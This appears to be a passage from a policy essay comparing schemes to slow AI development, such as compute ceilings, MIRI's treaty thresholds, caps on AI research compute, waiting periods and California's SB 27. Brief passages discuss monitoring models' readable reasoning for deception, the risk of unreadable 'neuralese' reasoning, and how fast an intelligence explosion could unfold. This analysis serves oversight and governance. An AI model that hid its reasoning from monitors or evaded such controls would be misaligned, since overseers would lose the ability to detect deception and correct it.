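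At an extinction risk of 1% a year, that ratio is 10, so people should run the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption. If extra consumption loses value slowly (log utility), they run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value somewhat faster, they stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. At a risk of 2% a year, the ratio is 5, and they should never start.

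Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up", and this simple model leaves out safety research, so it cannot be used to work out how long a stage should last. It does show that a promise of enormous wealth deserves little weight if people already live comfortably. Jones finds an important exception for AI that lengthens lives, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

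Bostrom builds on that exception. He considers only people alive today, assumes they have 40 years left on average, and supposes that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400. In the simplest comparison, launching it immediately beats never launching it as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%. But people can also wait for safer methods, and then the best delay depends on the starting risk and on how fast safety research reduces it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

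| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Someone who thinks the risk is 50% and that research removes a tenth of it each year should therefore want a delay about as long as Plan A. But the results are sensitive to how much people care about the distant future. If they discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best delay when the risk is 50% and research reduces it very slowly rises from zero to 29 years.

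Bostrom then lets the speed of research vary. He expects rapid progress once researchers have the real system to study, followed by diminishing returns. The best policy is often to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause before full deployment. In his main scenarios, the pause lasts between a few months and 6.3 years. It resembles Plan A's hold more than MIRI's early halt, though Bostrom would often move quickly through the years in which Plan A raises AI capabilities slowly. His conclusion depends heavily on the expected rapid progress, which would not happen if Soares is right to distrust alignment work done with human-level AIs.

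How long the stages should take also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom's 2026 paper gives no weight to future generations and says a full judgement would have to include other factors. His 2003 work showed that counting everyone who might ever live can justify very long delays if they make extinction less likely. *Full speed ahead*, a response on Olle Häggström's blog, interprets the 2026 paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

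Pausing with a powerful AI already running is risky. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) weighs that risk against the protection that research gives later. The risk falls as researchers learn, so the first months are the most dangerous. At the learning rate in Gan's example, a five-year pause adds as much risk as about 11.5 months at the starting level, and the first year accounts for 7.5 of those months. By this measure, a government that has completed the first year of Plan A's hold has little reason to end it early. But if researchers learn nothing, every month is as dangerous as the first, and the pause only does harm.

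### A decade or a generation

The AI Futures Project says in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a slower schedule would be better if it were achievable. Some of its collaborators think it is. A staff member at Lightcone, a nonprofit that worked on Plan A, would prefer a halt of more than 25 years. As an alternative, they suggest severely restricting the supply of chips while algorithms continue to improve, which they think could provide 15 to 30 years in many cases.

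In the same launch discussion, one commenter says people could use a longer halt to make themselves more intelligent. The commenter compares building superintelligence now to making an irreversible decision while drunk, and suspects that humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. If that is right, another ten years of ordinary research would not help much, but wiser people might find options that nobody has thought of yet. Bostrom says that Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky have suggested a narrower plan, in which a small team of genetically engineered geniuses would guide the world through the transition.

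Kokotajlo doubts that enhancement matters as much as its supporters think. Enhanced people might race to superintelligence too, and get there sooner because they are cleverer. He also thinks it very unlikely that the whole population's intelligence could be raised by three standard deviations within 60 years. Even if everything went quickly, he thinks it would take at least about 40 years, since the first enhanced children would have to grow up before most parents accepted the idea.

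The objection about timing is the stronger of the two, although it has less force against a small team. An agreement with a 5% yearly chance of collapse has only a 13% chance of lasting 40 years. Even at 2%, the chance is 45%. In the worked example, a plan of 25 years or more can be best only if research is slow and the yearly chance of collapse is below about 4%. Supporters of a long halt therefore need an unusually durable agreement or a reason, such as successful enhancement, to expect the later decades to be much more productive than the early ones.

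### The case against any timetable

Many people think superintelligence is too far away to justify either plan. Mowshowitz disagrees, but considers this the strongest objection to Plan A "in some ways". One critic he mentions, Joshua Saxe, points to radiologists, who kept their jobs despite confident predictions that AI would take them. If the danger is decades away, a ceiling imposed now delays useful products and gives governments new powers, while researchers spend the time studying systems that may have little in common with the dangerous ones. Bostrom similarly argues that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help.

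Evidence from 2026 has weakened the claim that AI progress is slow, but it has done less to weaken Timothy B. Lee's doubt that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Someone can expect AI to outperform every human expert within a few years and still think that physical experiments, institutions and other people would limit what it could do. That person has reason to want rules on the use of AI, but much less reason to accept ten years of limits on building it.

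Sceptics would find it easier to accept a regime that begins when AI reaches a certain level of capability rather than in a certain year. If they are right, AI will never reach that level, and the regime will require little beyond monitoring. MIRI's treaty lacks this advantage because it would stop larger training runs from the first day.

### Dates or capability levels

Richard Ngo, who helped critique Plan A during its writing, recommended removing all the dates because readers would fixate on 2040 and ignore the details. Mowshowitz answers that a scenario without dates would be impossible to judge. He is probably right about a story. In a treaty, everyone knows when a date has arrived, whereas governments can argue for years about whether a model has reached a given level. But a date set in advance can't reflect what researchers have learned in the meantime.

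Bostrom compares the two approaches by adding safety tests to his model. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so one with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five. Even tests this crude improve the expected result in all eight of his scenarios. In one, the average wait rises from 3.9 to 5.1 years and the risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, people launch about two years sooner and accept a slightly higher risk, because waiting longer is not worthwhile after good test results.

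There is a case for starting each new stage when the evidence is good enough, rather than on a fixed date. This approach loses its advantage if governments ignore bad results, and a regime with no dates at all could become the permanent ban that Bostrom warns about. Dates are more useful for setting when governments must review the evidence, or the minimum length of a stage, than for starting the next stage automatically.

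Plan A's start date, 2029, shows the problem. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, a month after Plan A came out, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this speedup less than a 4% chance by November. All of them now expect that by the end of 2027 a company would probably do better with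 AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The forecasts depend heavily on an estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also could not establish why their model had been wrong. But they tried several methods, and even the slowest of the simple ones puts the automated researcher in mid-2028. That method extrapolates how much faster employees say AI makes them. A deal in 2029 would probably come too late to prevent an automated researcher, and perhaps too late for the ceiling that Plan A sets for the mid-2030s.

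The case for several years of alignment work at expert level does not depend on when that work begins. The start date does have to change, and the authors now want an industry-wide pause first. If governments began work on the monitoring equipment in December 2026, it might be ready between late 2027 and late 2028, so the first stage would have to begin with a pause that neither country could yet fully verify.

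## Limiting training compute and research

The ceiling for each stage has to be a written rule that an inspector can check. Most proposals limit the computation used to train a model rather than the model's ability, because nobody knows how capable a model is until a developer has trained it, and by then a dangerous system may already exist. Developers can estimate the amount of computation before a training run starts, and inspectors can check it afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law journal, adds that such a limit doesn't affect universities and small companies, because they can't afford runs of that size.

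The article recommends using a threshold only as a filter to pick out models for officials to examine more closely. Current laws work roughly this way. The EU treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) as a possible systemic risk, and California counts a model as frontier above 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers above these thresholds have extra duties but may continue training. In a staged regime, developers may not train above the threshold, so choosing the wrong number matters much more.

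### A ceiling at 10²⁴

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, allows anyone to carry out training runs below 10²² FLOP, bans runs above 10²⁴, and requires approval and inspection for those in between. It also sets a tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model, since developers could otherwise keep improving the powerful models they already had.

These limits are low. The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of California's threshold. A training run of that size costs around a million dollars, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation.

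MIRI explained the choice in a separate post. Its main reason is that nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can automate AI research. Scaling laws relate the size of a training run to how well the model predicts text, but they can't be used to predict what the model will be able to do. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Scaling laws also depend on algorithms and data staying the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the driver should brake because the distance is unknown.

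MIRI also expected a year or two to pass before any treaty took effect. By then, better algorithms would make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable, so the limit had to be low enough to allow for that improvement.

The lower threshold has to be high enough that hobbyists don't break the law by accident. Inspectors would prefer a high ceiling, because a run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run on 1,000. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need 730 days at full speed to reach 10²⁴. But they could reach 10²² in about a week, so the rule guards much better against large violations than small ones. MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably monitor clusters this small anyway.

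MIRI calls its thresholds a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to build superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins, and that secret research won't later make 10²² enough. One commenter on MIRI's post thinks 10²⁰ might already be enough, which a single H100 can perform in about a day. Nobody has shown this, but it can't be ruled out. If the commenter is right, no limit on training runs would be enforceable, however low, and a sensible plan could not depend on one.

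### How a fixed threshold weakens

As algorithms improve, reaching a given ability takes less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a gain in compute efficiency. If efficiency grows by a factor of g every year, a regulator who wants to keep capability constant has to divide the original compute threshold by gᵗ after t years.

Most estimates put g at about 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several for large language models, including Epoch AI's finding that the computation needed halves every eight months (a factor of 2.8 a year), Amodei's guess of about 4, and an estimate of about 3 from Gundlach and colleagues. With g = 3, ten years of progress would reduce MIRI's ceiling by a factor of about 59,000, from 10²⁴ to 1.7 × 10¹⁹. A single H100 could do that much training in under five hours.

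The true rate may be far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest training run that has reached each level of capability and measures how fast that minimum falls. A weighted average gives a factor of about 60 a year, and the median gives about 16. MIRI expected a factor of roughly 20 for the following year.

The lower estimates mostly cover the main training run, whereas MIRI's method also captures improvements in the training that follows it. That makes MIRI's measure more useful for setting a ceiling, since a regulator needs to know the least compute anyone would need to reach a forbidden level of capability. But it is probably too high, because developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the tests or trained them on data that contained the answers. A factor of 20 is a reasonable working figure for the next year or two. Epoch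 AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some support to a figure above 3. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

| Yearly gain (g) | Ceiling needed after 2 years | After 5 years | When one H100 could do the largest permitted run in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
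| 3 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 8.5 years |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10²² | 9.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.8 years |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 3.1 years |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 years |

Extending the bottom rows to ten years gives implausible results. At a factor of 20, the ceiling would end up at about 10¹¹ FLOP, which a phone can do in roughly a second, and it is hard to believe that anyone will ever train a strong general model with so little compute. The high rates must slow down at some point, but about three years at those rates would be enough to make the ceiling useless.

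A limit on computing power would also slow progress in algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. The most important of DeepSeek's innovations also work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, although the company is usually cited as a counterexample. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours despite export controls that kept the best chips from it, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for a comparable model.

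*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that if computing power grew half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete would also grow half as fast. Its model assumes that spending on computation drives algorithmic progress, which rules out an intelligence explosion from software alone. That assumption looks less safe than it did in 2025, now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that such an explosion would quickly make measures of computing power out of date for the leading developers.

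So the threshold has to keep falling, and the limit on unmonitored chips has to fall with it. If that limit fell by a factor of 3 a year, it would shrink from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. At a factor of 20, this would take about eleven months. After that, inspectors would have to check ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this could be done and think it would be wrong to try.

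The treaty's voting rules make the problem worse. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could lower a threshold at once, but only for thirty days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the lower threshold. If they couldn't agree, the old threshold would return, and the level of capability it permits would keep rising.

### What counts as training

There is no standard way to count training computation. Most published estimates include only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns from a huge body of general data. They leave out test runs and everything after pre-training.

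This made sense when the later steps were small. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a computer rewards its successes. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guessed that OpenAI spent about as much computation on this step for its o3 model as it had on pre-training GPT-4, and that companies had enough chips to increase that amount about thirtyfold. A rule that counted only pre-training would have missed most of what made o3 better than its predecessor.

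MIRI's draft counts later training and applies the 10²³ limit to any further training of a pre-treaty model. But a developer could still avoid the limit by dividing one long run into several short ones, unless the rule adds them together. The EU's rule does this by counting all the computation that goes into improving a model before release, including any used to generate artificial training data. A treaty would probably need a similar rule, and inspectors would then need a record of each model's whole history instead of a log of one run.

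Computation at the time of use is harder to regulate. Answering one question takes very little compute compared with training, but a popular model answers so many that the total can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Developers can also make a model perform better by letting it work longer on each question, or by running many copies on the same problem. A training threshold doesn't limit any of this. If two companies owned identical models trained under the threshold, the one with a hundred times as many chips could get much more out of its copy.

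Scher and colleagues accept this limitation because they want the halt to begin before any model is dangerous just to run. Aguirre's cap on the computation used to run a system would help, but a cap high enough for ordinary business use might also allow a good deal of AI research. Governments would need a separate rule for companies' internal use of AI in research.

### Restricting research as well

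If better algorithms make the compute threshold less effective, a regime can try to stop people from finding them. MIRI's treaty would do this, and would also ban research that could help someone evade inspection. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, and say they are not excited about them.

They give three reasons for doing it anyway. The first is the steady yearly gain. The second is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A jump like that during the treaty might come with almost no warning. The third is that someone might find a way of building AI that is entirely different from today's and needs far fewer chips.

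Restrictions could work quite well against the steady gain even if some research evaded them. If they reduced g from 3 to 1.3, the ceiling would have to fall only to about 7 × 10²² after ten years, instead of 1.7 × 10¹⁹. They are much less reliable against a jump or a new paradigm, because one success anywhere could be enough.

How much a ban would harm science depends on which research it covers, and a narrow ban is difficult to write. A treaty that bans only work on today's kind of model gives researchers a reason to look for another kind, while one that covers anything that might lead to superintelligence restricts a lot of harmless work. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft's definition of AI may be too broad and should probably exclude tools like spellcheckers. They hope to do little damage outside AI, though the ban may have to be fairly broad within it. They estimate that only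 thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so most scientists would never notice the rule, but it could end the careers of the few it covers.

Limits on AI research would have precedents. The US government restricts the publication of nuclear research and, since the Second World War, has limited what engineers can publish about military radar. But those restrictions mostly keep others from getting designs that a government already has, while a ban on AI research would aim to prevent anyone, including the government, from making the discovery. Restrictions on chemical weapons are a closer comparison, although AI research has far more commercial value.

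Plan A takes almost the opposite approach and requires companies to publish their research. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo argued that publishing the research would let outside scientists judge whether a training method was safe. People would not have to rely on a small regulator that a company might capture, or that might be harsher on companies it disliked.

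In the AI Futures Project's launch discussion, one commenter objects that rules for giant data centres won't matter if researchers can still communicate freely, because they will probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. The commenter notes that most advances in AI spread because people gave them away, as Google researchers did when they published the transformer. The commenter would require security clearances for advanced AI research and make it a crime to share the results.

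Kokotajlo replied that such limits on speech would also damage public debate about the risks and make it harder for outsiders to assess a safety case. He was open to the limits if there was political will for them and a way to reduce the harm. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials monitored each other's laboratories but published nothing, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm found there, and each could use it secretly. The deal would then survive only if both governments were too frightened of the technology to use the algorithm.

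How much this objection matters depends on how likely researchers are to find a breakthrough that needs little computing power. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan argues that sudden improvements of this kind have been rare, and that people have tried for years to build brain-like systems without success. This is decent evidence that such a breakthrough is unlikely while humans do the research at their usual speed. It is weaker evidence about the 2030s under Plan A, when millions of expert-level AIs would be available to have ideas, even if the rules forbid them to work on this problem. The objection is therefore stronger against Plan A's later stages than against a halt that starts now.

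### More chips or better software

As the ceiling on AI capabilities rises, developers can reach it by training larger models with known methods or by finding better methods for the chips they have. Plan A relies mostly on adding chips. It would hold software nearly still from about 2030 while the world's computing power kept growing. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests starting with the reverse, a ban on new chips and chip factories while software advances slowly.

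The safety argument for allowing plenty of chips is mainly that they help keep models' reasoning readable. Today's reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language, which people can check for signs of deception. A more efficient design might reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call neuralese. Developers with plenty of chips can get more ability from a very large model that still reasons in words, but a shortage puts them under pressure to switch to neuralese. According to Astral Codex Ten, careful monitoring of readable reasoning is part of the case that Plan A's expert-level AIs can be kept under control.

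Chips are also easier to control than algorithms. A covert project can copy an algorithm in seconds, but it has to buy, house and power its chips. Forethought calls the first advantage "a big deal" and accepts the second. It thinks developers could reduce leaks by improving security and favouring algorithms that work only at large scale or on specialised hardware. It also argues that somebody will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems, so large readable models only postpone the problem. Postponing it may still be very valuable if those models can help solve it.

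Plan A's choice creates an overhang, because every chip added during the slowdown would be available for an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. Forethought takes its growth figures from one of Plan A's own supplements. In those figures, computing power grows about fivefold a year (0.7 of a power of ten) for three years from 2030, making it roughly 100 times larger by 2033. It then grows by another factor of about 100 over one more year at that rate and six slower years, so by 2040 it is about 10,000 times larger than in 2030.

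Forethought then uses an estimate, which it attributes to the AI Futures Project, that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so the explosion goes 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. By 2040 there have been four steps, and 5⁴ is 625, or roughly 600. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess of about three times per step, which makes a large difference after four of them:

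| If the deal collapses in | Computing power compared with 2030 | An explosion that would have taken a year, at 5 times faster per step | At 3 times faster per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The shortest times are hard to believe. One commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* says that more chips can't speed up some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to show a result. If a tenth of the year's work is like this, the explosion would still last 37 days with a 625-fold speed-up of everything else, and about 50 days with a 25-fold speed-up, so the extra chips after 2033 would make little difference. Nobody knows the real fraction, and AIs might find ways round many of the delays, but the 14-hour figure requires them to find a way round all of them.

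Even five or six weeks would give two governments very little time to notice what was happening and agree on a response. A country that left the deal could also immediately use every published method that the governments had banned as too risky. More countries and companies would own enough chips to try. A member of the Plan A team, commenting on Mowshowitz's post, put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before superintelligence arrived in 2040 at about 50%. Plan A's remedy is to let each side destroy the other's new data centres if that happens, which works only if leaders are willing to do it.

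The harm from the overhang depends on what would have happened without it. Forethought notes that if an ordinary intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk was 10%, Plan A could cause the event it is meant to prevent. People who are moderately worried about AI therefore have more reason to dislike the overhang than people who are extremely worried.

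Freezing both chips and software would not fully remove the problem. MIRI's treaty leaves existing chips running, and Scher and colleagues accept that a country which abandoned the treaty might move quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could give everyone else a decade or more of warning, but hundreds of millions of people would lose services they use.

Forethought leans towards letting software advance before chips, though it isn't sure this is safer. It argues that governments could add chips later if software turned out to be the more dangerous route, whereas a country that has built thousands of data centres will be very reluctant to tear them down. This is persuasive about chips, but software progress isn't reversible either, since governments can't make people forget an algorithm the way they can demolish a data centre. The better argument for limiting chips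 first is that it slows both routes, because many software improvements depend on scale. Limiting software does little to slow the growth of chips, and Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms find moderate evidence that it wouldn't even hold back software if computing power kept growing.

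## Slowing the use of AI to build better AI

Under a limit on training runs, a company could still use its existing models to design better ones. Several American proposals from the second half of 2026 would address this problem first. Companies could keep their chips and keep selling their products, but they would have to devote less computing power to making models more capable, or do that work with older models.

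The main reason to start here is that automated AI research could advance AI faster than governments can complete any of the later stages. If a government needs a year or two to install monitoring equipment, and more time to negotiate a ceiling, it is assuming that AI will still be manageable when it finishes. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points to the jump in cybersecurity skills that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and warns that in the worst cases, jumps of that size could come every week or every day. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that legislating becomes difficult when passing a bill takes longer than developing a new model.

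Such rules also have a practical advantage. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose them with almost no preparation, because it would need auditors inside a handful of American companies rather than a treaty.

Leicht sorts pacing into three types. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they go further, and speed limits restrict how much progress developers can make at a time. Leicht thinks lasting pacing needs all three, in sequence. A cap on research computing is an input limit. A waiting period is closest to a speed limit, although it restricts how soon a company can use a better model rather than how much better the model is. Safety gates take the most preparation, since someone has to write the standard and judge whether a developer meets it.

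Leicht also separates pacing from safety legislation. Someone could oppose detailed safety rules and still want slower progress, for example to give people defending computer networks time to catch up. If nobody has a workable plan for slowing progress when politicians become frightened, Leicht expects them to choose a crude one, such as shutting down one or two companies.

### Disclosure, then a cap

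At present, outsiders mostly have to take a company's word for how it uses its chips. Larsen and Dean would change that before limiting anything. Under their proposal, each company would:

1. Log every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it, on which chips, for how many hours, and whether the results feed into training.
2. Convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable. AI systems would do some of the sorting and people the rest.
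3. Publish the share of computing power that goes to each use, after an independent auditor has checked it.

In this scheme, capability research covers experimenting with algorithms and data, producing training data, training better models, and using AI agents to help with any of these. Work that improves both safety and capability counts as capability research.

A regulator could then cap the share. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with an imaginary company that devotes about two-thirds of its computing power to capability research and has to cut that to 20%. If the company owned chips equivalent to a million H100s, it would move them roughly like this:

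| Use | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 640,000 | 190,000 |
| Serving customers | 190,000 | 510,000 |
| Checking for misuse | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Safety and other research | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Idle | 70,000 | 70,000 |

(The published percentages are rounded, so the columns fall slightly short of a million.) Before the cap, about another 20,000 of the chips serving customers also count towards capability research, because the company trains on what customers do. The total for capability research therefore falls from 660,000 to 200,000 chips, a factor of 3.3, while customers get 2.7 times as much computing power as before.

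However, a cap on the share of chips used for capability research still lets the amount of research grow as the company adds chips. If the company doubled its chips every year, 20% of them would come to 660,000 after about 21 months, and it would be doing as much capability research as before the rule. The regulator would have to halve the permitted share each year to keep the amount constant. Even if the share stayed at 20%, the company would do less research than it would without the rule, but the cap suits a first stage better than a long one.

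### A waiting period

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. The November 30 sequel added a specific speed limit.

A waiting period would start when a company finishes training a model significantly more capable than its predecessors. For the next 60 to 90 days, the company could not use that model to improve future ones, so its researchers would keep using the previous model. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) notes that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's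 chain reaction under control.

A fixed wait before researchers can use a new model has more effect as research speeds up. A model that is 60 days old is only slightly out of date today. If research were going ten times as fast, 60 days would bring as much progress as 20 months do now, and researchers who had to use the older model would be much worse off. By contrast, a cap on research compute has most of its effect at the start. For this reason, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project would ideally combine the two, but they rate caps as equally good or slightly better if lawmakers will accept only one (elifland and romeo 2026, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*).

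Amodei defines the models that must wait as those with "significantly greater capabilities". A company that improved its model a little every week might never produce one that met this definition.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has also delayed the main training run for its next generation of models from November to January and is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more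 generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

### California's SB 27

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a bill State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California in December 2026, contains both a cap and a waiting period. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Analyzing SB 27*. They have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, so they are not neutral, but they criticize it at length.

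It would apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting computing power and staff, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A frontier model is any general-purpose model above that same threshold. The main dates are:

- **April 1, 2027.** The cap and the waiting period take effect. During the wait, a developer may train the new model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate frontier AI research.
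- **July 2027.** California's Office of Emergency Services gains the power to limit the rate of AI progress in other ways, or to set a minimum share of computing power for safety.
- **October 1, 2028.** Independent auditors begin to verify the reports in which developers disclose their models' capabilities and their use of computing power.

The percentage for the cap and the length of the wait are still blank. The wait closes the gap in Amodei's wording because it runs from the last time the developer changed the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so small weekly improvements would keep restarting it.

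The exemption for models below 10²⁵ FLOP creates another loophole. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms probably improve fast enough for a new model just under the threshold to beat the older, larger models that a company could use after waiting several months. A company could then do its research with small new models and lose little. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

The dates are an even bigger problem. For 18 months after the cap takes effect, nobody outside the company would have to check its figures, and the regulator would have no power to audit them. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can do AI research as well as the best humans is May 2027, and his colleagues' medians fall later that year. If they are roughly right, the cap would depend on the company reporting honestly throughout the period it is meant to cover. The fines are also uncertain. The maximum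 is the greater of $1 million per violation per day and a percentage of worldwide revenue that legislators have not specified. A million dollars a day comes to $365 million a year, which a company spending billions on research might accept as a business expense.

### Setting thresholds first

IFP would not impose a cap yet. It would have CAISI specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, building new applications, or making further automation safer.

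This approach has few downsides if automation turns out to be slow or harmless. It might also be easier to agree on, because people who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible can still agree on what to do if one begins. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster than it does today even after a threshold was crossed. The aim is to prevent daily jumps on the scale of Mythos.

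IFP's evidence that automation is advancing is fairly strong. In one open-ended AI safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. In a simple forecast, METR projected that AI would do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP found much less evidence that automation was already speeding up AI progress, and noted that Epoch AI's tests showed no acceleration as of August 2026. METR's November estimate for Anthropic has since weakened that part of the argument.

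The plan is slow, though. CAISI would first consult American and foreign AI companies, chipmakers and outside testers. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the blog Noahpinion, says that crossing a threshold would trigger "consideration of efforts to reallocate resources". A government that only starts to consider its options then could easily act too late. The plan would work much better if automated research arrives around 2030 than if it arrives in 2027. A regime could also combine the approaches by setting a loose cap now and using the thresholds to tighten it.

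### How much time the rules would buy

Most of the published estimates come from one group, the AI Futures Project, or use its model:

| Rule | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
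| The same wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

A wait can delay superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies to each new model in turn. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is still modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They conclude that Amodei's proposal would not provide the "extra year or two" he hoped for in his first essay.

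Lifland's estimate of the longer wait's effect generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement in an AI model from January 2027. He stresses that the figures are medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock's figures roughly agree with his, but they come from the same model as his, so they don't independently confirm them. That model also assigned a very low probability to the speedup that METR's figures implied in November.

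Anthropic's training delay has a tiny effect because the company has postponed one large run while its researchers keep running experiments and improving algorithms, and the run will benefit from what they find. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Six weeks does very little to postpone the danger, though Amodei calls it very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and commercially he may be right.

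The estimate that the 15% cap would cause a year's delay is rough, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) suggests that a company with 3.5 times as much computing power as a rival might do research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship holds, cutting the research share from 66% to 15% would make research about 2.1 times slower. Work that would have taken a year would then take a little over two, which is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate. But if the speed of research depended only half as strongly on computing power, the delay would be between five and six months. Larsen and Dean's estimate also assumes that companies obey the cap and that it starts within weeks, but a legislature is unlikely to act that quickly.

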